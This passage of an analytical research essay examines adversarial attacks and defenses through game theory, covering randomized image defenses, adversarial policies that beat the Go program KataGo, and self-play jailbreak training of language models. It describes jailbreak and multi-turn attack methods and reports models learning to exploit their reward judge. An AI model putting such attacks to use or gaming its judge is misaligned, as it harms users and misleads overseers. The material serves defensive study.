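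Hiding the draw is therefore most useful when failed attempts hurt the attacker, for example by getting their account blocked. The defender also has to make the draw after the input arrives, using random numbers that the attacker can't predict. Repeated queries can reveal where a defender randomizes. *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* (2018) simulates an attacker who sends each query several times and discards those that get inconsistent answers, which makes the attacks more successful.

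Attackers can also average over draws to find one change that works against most of them. Lucas and colleagues recount how this defeated an early defense that applied random transformations to images. Averaging can mislead attackers when the members have different weaknesses, as ARC demonstrated, but it works well when one change fools most of them.

The defender can also average over random draws. In *randomized smoothing*, a classifier labels many noisy copies of an image and takes a majority vote. Lucas and colleagues made this defense deterministic by reusing the same noise for every image, and found it as robust as with fresh noise once the vote included about five copies. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) proves that, for noise-based classifiers in general, a vote over draws fixed in advance performs much like the random original. The number of draws needed grows only with the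 logarithm of the number of possible attacks.

Lucas and colleagues conclude that developers should avoid randomness where they can, but one of their tests is less clear-cut. DiffPure, a defense that adds noise to an image and then removes it with an image-generating model, was 88% accurate under attack with fresh noise and 67% with the same noise every time. Alternating between two noise patterns raised accuracy to 83%. Most of the robustness remains without randomness, but 21 points depend on it, either because the attacker can't prepare for an unknown draw or because random noise makes a good attack harder to compute.

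## Go programs and the opponents trained to beat them

The rules of Go settle several things that were uncertain for image classifiers. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, and a player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The player who controls more of the board wins. White gets a few extra points for moving second, usually including a half point that rules out draws. Both players therefore know that one player's win is the other's loss.

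Go also has an optimal way to play without randomizing. Both players see the whole board, and rules against repeating a position keep the game finite, so in principle one could work backwards from finished games to find which color can force a win. Nobody has come close to doing this for the full-size board, which has about 10¹⁷² possible positions. But a program that played optimally would need no conjecture about its opponent. With colors drawn at random, no attacker could beat it more than half the time, so the value of the game is a 50% win rate for each side.

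### Learning from games against itself

KataGo is a strong open-source Go program whose development Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, describes. It starts from random play and learns only from games against itself. Its neural network has two main outputs. The *policy* gives a probability for each possible move, and the *value* estimates the chance of winning. Before moving, KataGo searches through possible continuations. At each position, the search next explores the move with the highest

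V + 1.1 × P × √N / (1 + n)

where V is the average value found so far after that move, P is the policy's probability for it, n is the number of times the search has tried it, and N is the total number of tries for all moves. Training then adjusts the policy towards the moves the search preferred and the value towards the actual result of the game. The improved network plays the next games.

The search uses the same formula to choose the opponent's replies, with V measured from the opponent's side. KataGo's implicit conjecture is therefore that the opponent evaluates positions exactly as KataGo does. This is correct in self-play because the opponent is a copy. Wu also trained the network to predict the opponent's next move, but the training data are KataGo's own moves, and the program never uses the prediction in play.

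The conjecture affects which replies the search examines. Suppose the search has tried replies 400 times at a position. A reply with a policy probability of 0.2 that it has tried 99 times gets a bonus of 0.044 added to V, while an untried reply with a probability of 0.001 gets only 0.022. If both have the same V, the search tries the first reply again. It would eventually try the unlikely reply, but a few tries don't help much if the network's evaluation of the resulting position is also wrong.

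### An attacker that can query its opponent

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained attackers against a frozen copy of KataGo. Each attacker starts with a random network and would lose every game against the full program, so it first plays older, weaker versions. It learns only from its own moves, since the aim is to beat KataGo, not imitate it.

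On the attacker's own turns, its search works much like KataGo's. On KataGo's turns, the search samples a move from KataGo's actual policy. The attacker must be able to run KataGo's network on any position it chooses, but it doesn't need to see the network's weights. The attacker's conjecture is exactly right when KataGo plays straight from its policy, and it underestimates KataGo when KataGo searches first. Wang and colleagues also built a version that simulates KataGo's whole search, but this multiplied the computation by the size of that search, and the simpler model was good enough.

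KataGo has no such access to the attacker. Its search keeps treating the opponent as a copy of KataGo, whatever the opponent has done earlier in the game.

### A trick with passing and a ring of stones

The first attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% as much computation as KataGo. It got KataGo to pass while the attacker was ahead on points, then passed as well, which ended the game. A human player might pass in such a position, because people would agree that some of the attacker's stones were dead and remove them before counting. Wang and colleagues had switched off KataGo's features for playing by human conventions, and it lost under rules it had trained on, so the losses don't suggest that it was mistaken about the payoffs.

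Wang and colleagues then barred KataGo from passing early and trained a second attacker, which gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures it. The attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo's search took 4,096 steps, called *visits*, before each move. They estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at that setting. With ten million visits, which can take over an hour per move, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. Its estimated chance of winning typically stayed above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring.

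Since the value of the game is 50%, the result at 4,096 visits puts KataGo's exploitability at 47 percentage points or more. The attacker is nevertheless a poor Go player, and even amateurs beat it. Its training took 14% of KataGo's computation by the original estimate, or 10% according to Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*

The attack transferred only weakly to other programs, winning 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo without further training. Its search still predicted KataGo's moves, so its conjecture about these opponents was wrong. The weakness itself was much more widespread. One of Wang's co-authors, a Go expert, learned the ring strategy from game records and used it without computer help to beat KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits. The same player won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on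 a public server, and also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start.

By contrast, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, had a two-stone head start when he beat KataGo 2–1 in July 2026. According to 信報財經新聞's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026), a Hong Kong news report, the deciding game was mostly a steady contest over territory.

### Three defenses and the attacks that followed

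KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions where a ring attack was already under way. They later raised that share to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against a KataGo that used only 32 visits.

Tseng and colleagues tested this defense and two others. In one, they alternated nine rounds of attack and defense. The defender played 18% of its training games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself. The attacker then trained against the updated defender. With 256 visits, each defender quickly learned to win more than 95% of games against the attacker it trained on.

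For the other, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, in which each layer passes information only between neighboring points, with a *vision transformer*, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. They estimate that the new program reached the level of top human players with 32,768 visits. The original attacker won only 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits, even though it had no special training against rings.

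All three defenses lost many games to attackers trained against them. The last column gives the attacker's total training computation as a share of the defender's.

| Defender | New attack | Defender's visits | Attacker's win rate | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
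| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, from the ninth round | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, from the ninth round | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, trained separately | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones, and the rule against repeating a position then stops it from recapturing. The large figure for the vision transformer is a little misleading because it includes training the original attacker. Adapting that attacker took about 409 days on one graphics processor, compared with 563 for the defender.

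The defenses did make attacks harder. The separately trained attacker in the table won only 4% of games once the defender had 4,096 visits. The 42% at 65,536 visits is also below the 50% that a copy of the defender would win, but it still means that a very strong program often loses to an opponent with what Tseng and colleagues call a "weak, degenerate strategy". The nine rounds made the defender weaker at ordinary Go. With both programs at 4,096 visits, it lost 66% of its games to the KataGo it had started from.

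The nine rounds did not cycle as the linear classifier's training did. Given at least 16 visits, the defenders generally beat attackers from every earlier round, because their training data still included those games. They still failed because what they learned about one kind of ring didn't carry over to the next. Tseng and colleagues say that people barely notice the differences between these attacks and can defend against all of them the same way, by capturing the attacker's stones inside the ring before losing the ring.

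Finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as training the defender against them. Tseng and colleagues suggest that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually protect a Go program completely, but only after someone finds a way to produce the attacks with less computation.

Researchers have since continued to look for a better network. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, combined convolutional and transformer layers, which reduced what they call the attack probability from 70.44% to 23.91% on 24 games provided by Wang and colleagues. However, these games came from the original attacker, and the other defenses had also passed that test. Shih, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers*, still list such attacks among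 the known imperfections of programs trained like KataGo.

### Wrong conjectures and bad moves

In self-play, each side's conjecture about the other is correct and the payoffs are known. By Aumann and Brandenburger's Preliminary Observation, if KataGo were also a best response to itself, two copies would be in equilibrium, and no attacker could win more than half its games against KataGo. But an attacker wins 97% of them, which makes it a far better response to KataGo than KataGo is. So the condition that fails in self-play is rationality.

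The conjecture is also wrong against an outside attacker, but that would not harm an optimal player. Once a ring is on the board, whether the attacker can capture it doesn't depend on anyone's beliefs. KataGo has all the information it needs but still misjudges the position, even after a search of ten million visits.

The conjecture matters less directly, through the training data. In the discussion of the post *Go has been un-solved*, Wu estimated that large rings occur naturally in fewer than 0.1% of games. Copies of KataGo rarely build them against each other, so the network has few examples of them to learn from.

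Wu also suggested that KataGo's convolutional network may instead learn to count a group's *liberties*, the empty points next to it, by passing a running total from stone to stone. This works for a chain with two ends, but around a ring the total can come back to where it started and include the same liberties twice. For example, a ring with four liberties might be counted as having eight. When two groups are trying to capture each other, the one with more liberties usually wins. If the ring's opponent has six, KataGo would therefore evaluate the ring as winning when it is about to be captured. Wu was more than 70% confident in the general explanation.

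The vision transformer's defeat is evidence against the idea that convolution causes the weakness, though the shortage of examples could mislead either kind of network. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely remaining cause, because a program that only plays opponents of equal strength may stop exploring. Ju and colleagues' results suggest that self-play can't be the only cause. The convolutional network with the 70.44% attack probability had never played itself and had learned from a million games between strong human players, in which large rings are also rare.

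Adding examples corrects only some of the mistakes. Commenting on *Beyond the Board*, a post about the second paper, Wu pointed out that rings vary in size, liberties, the state of the group inside and many other ways, with too many combinations for a few examples to cover. An attacker needs to find only one combination that works. The gift attack exploits a similar gap. The rule against repetition changes the right move in only a tiny fraction of positions, and Wu found that the network's predictions did not account for the rule in the positions the attack creates.

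The nine rounds show roughly how much a better conjecture helps the defender. Training against a particular attacker teaches the defender what that attacker does, and cuts the attacker's wins from most games to less than 5%. So most of the losses to any known attacker can be blamed on the defender not having expected it. But the next attacker wins again with a slightly different ring, which an optimal player would handle without having met it. The underlying problem is therefore imperfect optimization, and the wrong conjecture mainly determines which mistakes survive training.

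There is similar evidence from other games. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) reviews arguments that self-play can produce strong programs that never learn perfect play, even in games like Nim, where a short formula gives the best move. *GARIP* (2026) tested self-play in Connect Four, Othello, Animal Shogi and Hex by training a new opponent against each frozen program. Training a program with a running average of its past versions as a reference made it harder to exploit, but only in games where ordinary self-play went in cycles. The ring attacks on KataGo don't obviously depend on such a cycle, so this method might not help much against them.

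A defender could also make the attacker's conjecture less accurate. All these attackers trained against a program that had stopped learning, so what they learned about it stayed true. Tseng and colleagues suggest updating the defender while attackers are still searching for a weakness, so that their knowledge goes out of date. But a new version that misjudged the same rings would still lose to anyone who knew how to build one.

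## Language models trained against a language-model attacker

A *jailbreak* is a prompt that gets a language model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. Several research groups now train one model to write jailbreaks while another learns to resist them. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes Self-RedTeam, in which a single network plays both roles, as KataGo plays both colors. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) describes AdvGame, which has two networks and rewards that are not zero-sum. *MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of the same name, in which two networks take turns learning.

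In all three systems, the defender reads the prompt before answering, so it might not need a conjecture about what the attacker will send. In that case, several of Aumann and Brandenburger's conditions would no longer matter.

### How the games work

Each round starts from a *seed*, a plain request that is either harmful or benign. The attacker rewrites the seed without changing its purpose, and the defender answers the rewritten prompt. If the seed is harmful, the attacker tries to get a harmful answer. If it is benign, the attacker tries to get a refusal, so the defender can't win by refusing everything. A judge model supplies the rewards.

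Self-RedTeam's judge is a classifier that labels whether the prompt is harmful, whether the answer is harmful, and whether the answer is a refusal. The defender gains or loses h depending on whether its answer is harmless, and f depending on whether it was right to refuse or answer. The table gives the defender's total, counting a refusal as harmless.

| | Refuses | Answers harmlessly | Answers harmfully |
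|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompt | h + f | h − f | −h − f |
| Benign prompt | h − f | h + f | f − h |

The attacker gets the negative of this total. Both roles earn a further reward for writing out private reasoning before their public text, and the attacker also earns a reward for keeping harmful seeds harmful and benign seeds benign. Each role sees only the other's public text.

AdvGame's judge compares texts in pairs, because language models are better at choosing between two answers than at scoring one. The attacker writes two versions of the seed, the defender answers each version twice, and training makes the texts the judge prefers more likely. On harmful seeds, the judge prefers answers that *deflect*, meaning they steer the user towards safe information on a related subject.

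MAGIC scores answers much as Self-RedTeam does, but it freezes one network while training the other. It first trains its attacker on worked examples of rewriting, because ordinary models often refuse to write jailbreaks.

### A theorem that every answer is safe

Liu and colleagues prove a theorem about a simplified zero-sum version of their game. The defender gets −1 for an unsafe answer and 0 or more for a safe one, and a plain refusal scores 0. The theorem states that at a Nash equilibrium the defender answers *every* prompt safely, including prompts that the attacker never sends. The proof is by contradiction:

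1. Suppose that, at equilibrium, the defender gives an unsafe answer to some prompt x.
2. An attacker that always sends x would hold the defender's reward to −1.
3. The equilibrium attacker does at least as well as any other attacker, so the defender's reward at equilibrium must also be −1.
4. A defender that refuses everything gets at least 0.
5. The defender could therefore gain by switching to refusal, so the original pair was not an equilibrium.

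The third step requires a zero-sum game. An attacker with some other goal might have no reason to send x, so the unsafe answer could persist at equilibrium.

The argument can also be made without beliefs. In a zero-sum game, the defender's equilibrium strategy is a maximin strategy. Refusing everything guarantees 0, while a strategy with one unsafe answer guarantees only −1, so no maximin strategy contains an unsafe answer. A defender that could find its maximin strategy would therefore be safe whatever it believed about the attacker.

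Wen and colleagues point out a gap in the theorem. If the defender's answers are partly random, as a language model's usually are, the theorem guarantees only that the average score on each prompt is at least 0. Suppose there are only two prompts. On the first, no answer scores higher than a refusal, which scores 0. On the second, a helpful answer scores 0.9 and a harmful one scores −1. A defender that refuses the first prompt, and answers the second helpfully 60% of the time and harmfully 40% of the time, averages 0.14 on the second. The attacker therefore sends the first prompt, where the defender scores 0. Neither side can gain by changing its strategy, so this is an equilibrium even though the defender often answers the second prompt harmfully.

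A defender that refuses both prompts is in equilibrium with the same attacker, so the theorem doesn't guarantee usefulness either. Nash equilibrium only weakly constrains answers to prompts that the attacker doesn't send.

MAGIC's theory uses *subgame-perfect* equilibrium, in which the defender must respond optimally to each prompt, whether or not the attacker would send it. In the example, the defender must then always give the helpful answer to the second prompt. The proof of safety relies on the fact that the defender's average score on a prompt equals the best possible score only if every answer it might give has that score. Some refusal or safe fallback scores at least 0, so the best score is at least 0, and every answer the defender might give is safe.

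This guarantee is stronger than Liu and colleagues', but it nearly restates its assumptions, because a defender that always gives the highest-scoring answer never gives a low-scoring one if a safe answer is available. The proof doesn't use the attacker's strategy or require the game to be zero-sum.

### What the proof assumes

The proof requires refusal to be safe and to score at least 0. With the rewards in the table, the proof works if h is larger than f, because every refusal then scores above 0 and every harmful answer scores below 0. If f is larger, refusing a benign prompt scores below 0 and answering it harmfully scores above 0, so a nonnegative score no longer means that the answer is safe.

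The rewards for format and for faithfulness to the seed are not part of the zero-sum payoff. In an appendix on the theorem's scope, Liu and colleagues treat them as penalties that approximate constraints on which strategies the players may use. The payoff within those constraints is still zero-sum, so they conclude that the theorem applies "verbatim".

I doubt

 that it does, because one of the constraints forbids the defender to refuse benign queries. That rules out the defender in step 4, which refuses everything. The proof could use a defender that refuses only the harmful prompts, but someone would then have to show that the defender can tell which prompts are harmful, and the attacker's job is to make that difficult. The simpler repair is to drop the constraint and make h larger than f.

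"Safe" in the theorem means that the judge labels the answer safe. Liu and colleagues checked whether their model had merely learned to produce answers that its judge labels safe. They trained a version with a different classifier and evaluated it with the original one. Of 11 safety measures, 8 improved, which is good evidence that it had not. That remains a danger in other set-ups, though. When Paulus and colleagues had AdvGame's judge score answers one at a time, rewards on validation prompts improved, but the attack success rate on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, rose from 4.7% to 14.1%. They suspect that the models had learned to exploit the judge.

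The theorem also describes an equilibrium but does not show that training reaches one, a limitation noted in the appendix. Liu and colleagues take some encouragement from the defender's harmlessness rate, which settled near 100% during training. But that rate covers only the training attacker's prompts, and at equilibrium no prompt should work. PAIR, an outside attacker in which a language model repeatedly refines a single prompt, still succeeded 11% to 19% of the time against the three Qwen models they tested. Unless the judges disagree about what is harmful, those defenders had not reached the theorem's equilibrium.

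Wen and colleagues tested attackers and defenders from different stages of training against each other. They describe the game as stabilizing and reaching an equilibrium. The PAIR attack succeeded against their final defender 25% of the time. Two networks can stop improving against each other even though better strategies exist, because neither finds one by small steps.

### A defender that has already seen the prompt

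Paulus and colleagues observe that the defender's ideal strategy in AdvGame doesn't depend on the attacker's. They consider a *tabular* defender, which can set its answers to each input separately, as if in an enormous lookup table. Its best strategy is

π*(y | c, s, x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(R(c, s, x, y) / β)

Here x is the prompt, y the answer, s the seed and c its class (harmful or benign). R is the defender's reward, π₀ is the original model, and β sets the penalty for departing from π₀. The formula depends on the prompt but not on how likely the attacker was to send it.

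With β at 0.1, the value used in the experiments, a reward advantage of 1 multiplies the original model's odds of giving an answer over the alternative by about 22,000. If the original model gave an unsafe answer 99% of the time and otherwise a safe one whose reward is higher by 1, the penalty would still make the ideal defender give the unsafe answer about 0.4% of the time.

In the two-attack game, this defender would correspond to one that learns which attack is coming before it chooses what to harden against. It would block every attack without needing a conjecture about the attacker. Only the attacker would need a correct conjecture, because choosing the best prompt requires knowing how the defender will respond to each one.

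An image classifier also labels an image after receiving it, yet its attacker has the advantage of moving second, because the developer fixes the weights before the attacker studies them and picks an input. The fixed weights then produce an answer. Answering last helps the defender only if it can set its answer to each input independently and has all the information relevant to the choice, and real language models meet neither condition.

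### How the attacker's strategy comes back in

The ideal defender in the formula knows the seed and its class, but the real defender sees only the prompt. Paulus and colleagues note in an appendix that it has to infer the seed and class from the prompt.

A worried parent might ask which cleaning products are dangerous to mix, and so might someone planning to hurt people. Suppose that harmful and benign seeds are equally common, and that the attacker turns 30% of the harmful seeds and 10% of the benign ones into this question. The question then has a harmful purpose 75% of the time, and the defender may do best to deflect. If the two percentages were swapped, it would have a harmful purpose only 25% of the time, and the defender should probably answer. The defender's best response depends on the attacker's strategy, so the defender needs a conjecture about that strategy.

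AdvGame reduces this ambiguity by rejecting rewritten prompts that change the seed's purpose, but some questions serve either purpose equally well. Self-RedTeam avoids the problem in its rewards because its judge labels the rewritten prompt rather than the seed. Its defender therefore has all the information it needs to predict the label.

Limited capacity has a similar effect. The same weights produce the answers to all prompts, so training a model to refuse one kind of request can make it refuse harmless requests that look similar. Training therefore has to trade off mistakes on different prompts, and the training attacker's choice of prompts determines which mistakes are penalized most. In the extreme case, a defender that can handle only one of two attacks is playing the two-attack game again. Training also does little to improve the model's responses to prompts unlike any that the attacker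 sends.

AdvGame's results on Llama suggest that this matters in practice. Compliance with benign prompts written to resemble jailbreaks fell from 98.8% to 69.9%, while on Qwen it fell only from 100% to 94.4%. Paulus and colleagues blame the Llama attacker, which they think was too weak to produce enough varied benign prompts. In *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026), Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter defender once against a 7-billion-parameter attacker and once against a 14-billion-parameter one. The ideal defender would have been the same in both cases, but attacks from WildJailbreak, a large collection of disguised requests, succeeded 31.7% of the time after training against the smaller attacker and 21.2% after training against the larger one.

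Sharing weights between the roles adds another dependence, because an update that improves the attacks also changes the answers. *Reflections and Fragments* (2026) measured the directions in which the two roles' rewards push the weights. The directions conflicted when both roles used the same weights, but there was no systematic conflict between separately trained adapters (small sets of added weights). *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026), which describes another single-network system, however, expects the opposing pulls to produce a balance between creative attacks and safe answers. Liu and colleagues found that they had to normalize the two roles' rewards separately for a single network to learn from both.

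Paulus and colleagues raise the more basic objection that a network able to write harmful attacks when given the right instructions is necessarily unsafe as a defender. "Necessarily" seems too strong, since a model could write attacks only under its training instructions. But an outside attacker could try to imitate those instructions. Using a separate attacker network removes that risk.

### Why AdvGame's rewards are not zero-sum

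Paulus and colleagues reject zero-sum rewards because an attacker could win by learning to confuse the defender, without ever getting a harmful answer. If an attack on a harmful seed makes the defender produce nonsense, the defender has failed, since nonsense is not a good deflection. In a zero-sum game, the defender's failure counts as the attacker's success. The table illustrates this with payoffs of 0 and 1.

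| Answer to a harmful seed | Defender | Attacker, constant-sum | Attacker, AdvGame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deflection | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful answer | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Gibberish | 0 | 1 | 0 |

In AdvGame, the attacker's objective on each class of seed is the defender's objective on the other class. The attacker gets a reward when the defender complies on a harmful seed or deflects on a benign one, so it gets no reward for gibberish.

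The objection applies better to AdvGame's own judge than to Self-RedTeam's rewards. If Self-RedTeam's classifier labels gibberish as harmless and not a refusal, the attacker gets f − h when a harmful prompt produces gibberish, compared with f + h when it produces a harmful answer. On a benign prompt, the same labels make gibberish a complete success for the defender. This is a flaw in the rewards, but it gives the attacker no incentive to elicit gibberish.

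The experiments don't settle the question, because none of AdvGame's ablations changes only whether the rewards are zero-sum. The closest comparison is between Self-RedTeam and a version of AdvGame trained with ordinary scores, which differs mainly in having separate networks and rewards that are not zero-sum. On HarmBench, the attack success rate was 14.9% for this version, 16.8% for Self-RedTeam and 4.7% for the full AdvGame. On WildJailbreak, the rates were 22.3%, 41.1% and 8.5%, respectively. MAGIC, whose rewards are zero-sum except for the attacker's format reward, also produces a strong defender. Preference training and separate networks may therefore matter at least as much as the change in rewards.

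### How much safer the defenders became

Liu and colleagues compared self-play with defender-only training, in which the model learns from a fixed set of prompts. The table gives attack success rates for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, except in the last column, which gives its win rate against another model's answers in ordinary conversation. DAN is a collection of jailbreaks posted online. "Chat examples" are the model's own earlier answers to benign prompts, which help it keep its conversational ability.

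| Training | WildJailbreak | HarmBench | DAN | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.2% | 13.1% | 21.7% | 36.9% |
| Defender-only | 51.4% | 8.3% | 12.2% | 22.5% |
| Self-play | 27.2% | 4.6% | 4.0% | 21.0% |
| Defender-only, chat examples | 50.5% | 8.4% | 10.4% | 35.5% |
| Self-play, chat examples | 37.2% | 6.4% | 10.6% | 38.1% |

Attacks succeed about half as often after self-play as after defender-only training, but most of that advantage disappears on HarmBench and DAN when training includes the chat examples that restore conversational quality. With those examples, the two methods' attack success rates on HarmBench differ by at most two percentage points for three of the four smaller models. The exception is a Llama model without its original safety training, where attacks succeeded 22.1% of the time after self-play and 26.0% after defender-only training. Self-play keeps a clearer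 advantage on WildJailbreak, which is the source of the training seeds.

During training, the defender-only model quickly reached almost perfect harmlessness on its fixed prompts and then did worse on new ones. *CoDeL* (2026) shows the same pattern for agents that face prompt injections. When the set of attacks was fixed, their success rate fell from 40.4% to 4.5% within three rounds, after which the agents had little left to learn from them. When the attacker kept learning, the rate fell from 29.4% to 3.2% over ten rounds.

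Self-RedTeam's defender-only baseline appears to have trained on requests that no attacker had rewritten. Comparing Self-RedTeam with this baseline therefore can't separate the benefit of an attacker that adapts from the benefit of having any attacker at all. AdvGame and MAGIC both include versions with a frozen attacker, so their comparisons can separate the two.

Freezing AdvGame's attacker raised the attack success rate on WildJailbreak from 8.5% to 16.6%, but on HarmBench only from 4.7% to 5.1%. In MAGIC, the defender trained against a frozen attacker had a lower attack success rate on WildJailbreak than the full system (12.7% compared with 19.8%), but it was less useful. It complied with 81.2% of the benign requests in XSTest, a test for needless refusals, compared with 94.5% for the full system, and its conversational win rate was 23.5% instead of 33.2%. An adapting attacker seems to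 help, though in MAGIC it reduced needless refusals rather than successful attacks.

Paulus and colleagues tested AdvGame and Self-RedTeam on the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The first four columns are attack success rates, "benign" is compliance with benign WildJailbreak prompts, and Arena-Hard tests general usefulness.

| Defender | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | PAIR | Benign | Arena-Hard |
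|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 31.6% | 69.6% | 36.3% | 45.0% | 100% | 55.5 |
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8% | 41.1% | 36.3% | 37.2% | 98.4% | 52.2 |
| AdvGame | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% | 7.2% | 94.4% | 61.3 |

Wen and colleagues tested MAGIC on the same Qwen model with a different judge. The attack success rate fell from 36.3% to 5.5% on HarmBench, from 70.1% to 19.8% on WildJailbreak and from 32.7% to 4.3% on DAN, while compliance with benign requests fell only from 99.2% to 96.8%. General abilities changed little, except that the conversational win rate of the 14-billion-parameter model dropped from 38.1% to 31.0%. MAGIC did worse than AdvGame against attacks that adapt to the defender, such as PAIR, whose success rate fell from 44.4% to 25.3%.

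Measured compliance can depend as much on the judge as on the training method. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that their defender complied with 95.6% of benign XSTest prompts, compared with 81.2% for AdvGame, but they took AdvGame's figure from Paulus and colleagues. The original Qwen model scored 95.6% in Bullwinkel and colleagues' test and 82.4% in the earlier one, so neither method had much effect on compliance.

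### Does the attacker keep finding new attacks?

A defender learns only from the attacks it faces, so their variety matters. Liu and colleagues compared self-play with attacker-only training, in which the defender never changes. With the fixed defender, the attacker came to use a single tactic in 86.3% of its attacks. In self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 30%, and the attacks were 17.8% more diverse in meaning, because the attacker has a reason to switch tactics once the defender learns to resist one.

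Co-training doesn't always have this effect. In Bullwinkel and colleagues' experiments, the attacker settled on a narrow set of approaches even though the defender kept changing. The researchers suggest this explains the defender's 24% failure rate on DAN. Two methods for keeping the attacker's word choices varied didn't help, because the attacker expressed the same strategy in different words. The researchers also found that if both models start untrained, the defender quickly dominates, since deflecting a weak attack is easier than inventing a strong one.

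An attacker that learns new tactics may forget old ones, and the defender then stops practicing against them. *DARWIN* (2026) raises this concern about MAGIC and keeps a list of successful strategies instead of retraining an attacker. At production scale, OpenAI trains one attacker against several defenders at once, which also makes its attacks more diverse.

In *CHASE* (2026), the attacker and defender trained for three rounds. The average harmfulness score of the defender's answers under five attacks it had not trained on fell from 0.272 to 0.162 and then to 0.115, so the defender was still improving, but more slowly. Over the same rounds, the attacker's nominal success rate rose from 51% to 76% while the harmfulness of the answers it obtained fell by about half, so the success rate alone could have made the defender seem to be getting worse.

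### Attacks over several turns

Self-RedTeam is much weaker against X-Teaming, an attack that spreads a harmful request over several turns of conversation. One language model plans the attack and another carries it out. Liu and colleagues tested 50 harmful requests, with ten plans for each and three turns per plan.

| Qwen model | Success before training | Success after Self-RedTeam |
|---|---|---|
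| 3 billion parameters | 88% | 62% |
| 7 billion parameters | 88% | 80% |
| 14 billion parameters | 76% | 66% |

Wen and colleagues ran their own version of the test on the 7-billion-parameter model and counted a request as a success for the attacker if any of the ten plans worked. The attacker succeeded on 94.9% of requests against the original model, 89.9% against Self-RedTeam and 85.4% against MAGIC. Ten attempts make success likely even when each one often fails, but the rates for single attempts were also high, at 50.7%, 50.4% and 43.0% respectively. Self-RedTeam had almost no effect on the single-attempt rate.

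These results don't contradict the safety theorems, which cover only one prompt and one answer, but they show how much the theorems leave out. *Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense* (2025) models a conversation as rounds in which the defender commits to a reply and the attacker sees it before writing the next prompt. A reply that is harmless by itself, such as a polite redirection with some related information, can help the attacker write later prompts, so the best reply depends on what the attacker will do next. The defender has seen the latest prompt but not the ones that will follow, so it must either form a conjecture about them or plan for the worst continuation.

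### Do shared weights amount to shared knowledge?

Theorem A requires each player to know what the other expects. None of the training procedures for classifiers or Go programs ensured this, but Self-RedTeam might, because the same weights produce both the attacks and the answers.

There is a reasonable case that a single network playing both attacker and defender meets the conditions. The attacker's network already contains everything that determines how the defender will answer. When the defender learns to resist a tactic, the same update changes the attacker, whereas a separate attacker would discover the change only when its attacks failed. The two roles also learn from the same games, so their expectations have a single source, which at least resembles a common prior. Private reasoning doesn't violate the conditions, because the theorem allows players to hide their actions.

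But a network can contain information without being able to use it. The attacker could find out how the defender would answer a draft only by running the network in the defender's role on that draft. The attackers that beat KataGo did this with their opponent's network at every move. Self-RedTeam's attacker writes its prompt without testing it, and can use only its private reasoning to predict the answer.

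The rewards also encourage only half of the required knowledge. The attacker benefits from predicting the defender's answers, but the defender already has the prompt, so knowing what the attacker expected would rarely help it, and nothing in training rewards it for finding out. Shared weights are likely to provide, at most, an attacker that knows the defender's response rule. That would bring the pair closer to the Preliminary Observation than to Theorem A.

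KataGo's copies were right about each other in self-play, yet it still lost to an attacker trained against it, so even correct beliefs about the other player might achieve little. Two roles that share a network can share its blind spots, so the attacker may miss weaknesses that a different model would find. PAIR and X-Teaming use other models to write their attacks, and both still succeed against Self-RedTeam. AdvGame and MAGIC, which have separate networks, did better than Self-RedTeam in most of the direct comparisons, but they differ from it in too many other ways for this to be strong evidence about shared weights.

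Researchers could test this idea by asking the network, in its attacker role, to predict whether the defender will refuse a given prompt, and comparing its accuracy with that of a separately trained attacker. They could then ask the network, in its defender role, what the attacker had predicted. Theorem A would require both sets of predictions to be right. If only the first set were right, this would show that the attacker knows what the defender will do, but not that the defender knows what the attacker expects.

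## GPT-Red, GPT-5.6 and attackers met after release

In Self-RedTeam, the attacker can't test its prompt before using it. GPT-Red, an attack model that OpenAI described in July 2026, can test a draft on the defender and revise it. OpenAI trained GPT-Red against a population of defenders, using about as much computation as it had spent on reinforcement learning for its recent GPT-5 models. It then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. Since its release, GPT-5.6 has faced attackers who played no part in its training.

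### Inside the training loop

OpenAI turned ordinary training tasks, such as searching the web, reading email and fixing code, into games between GPT-Red and a defender. One round goes as follows:

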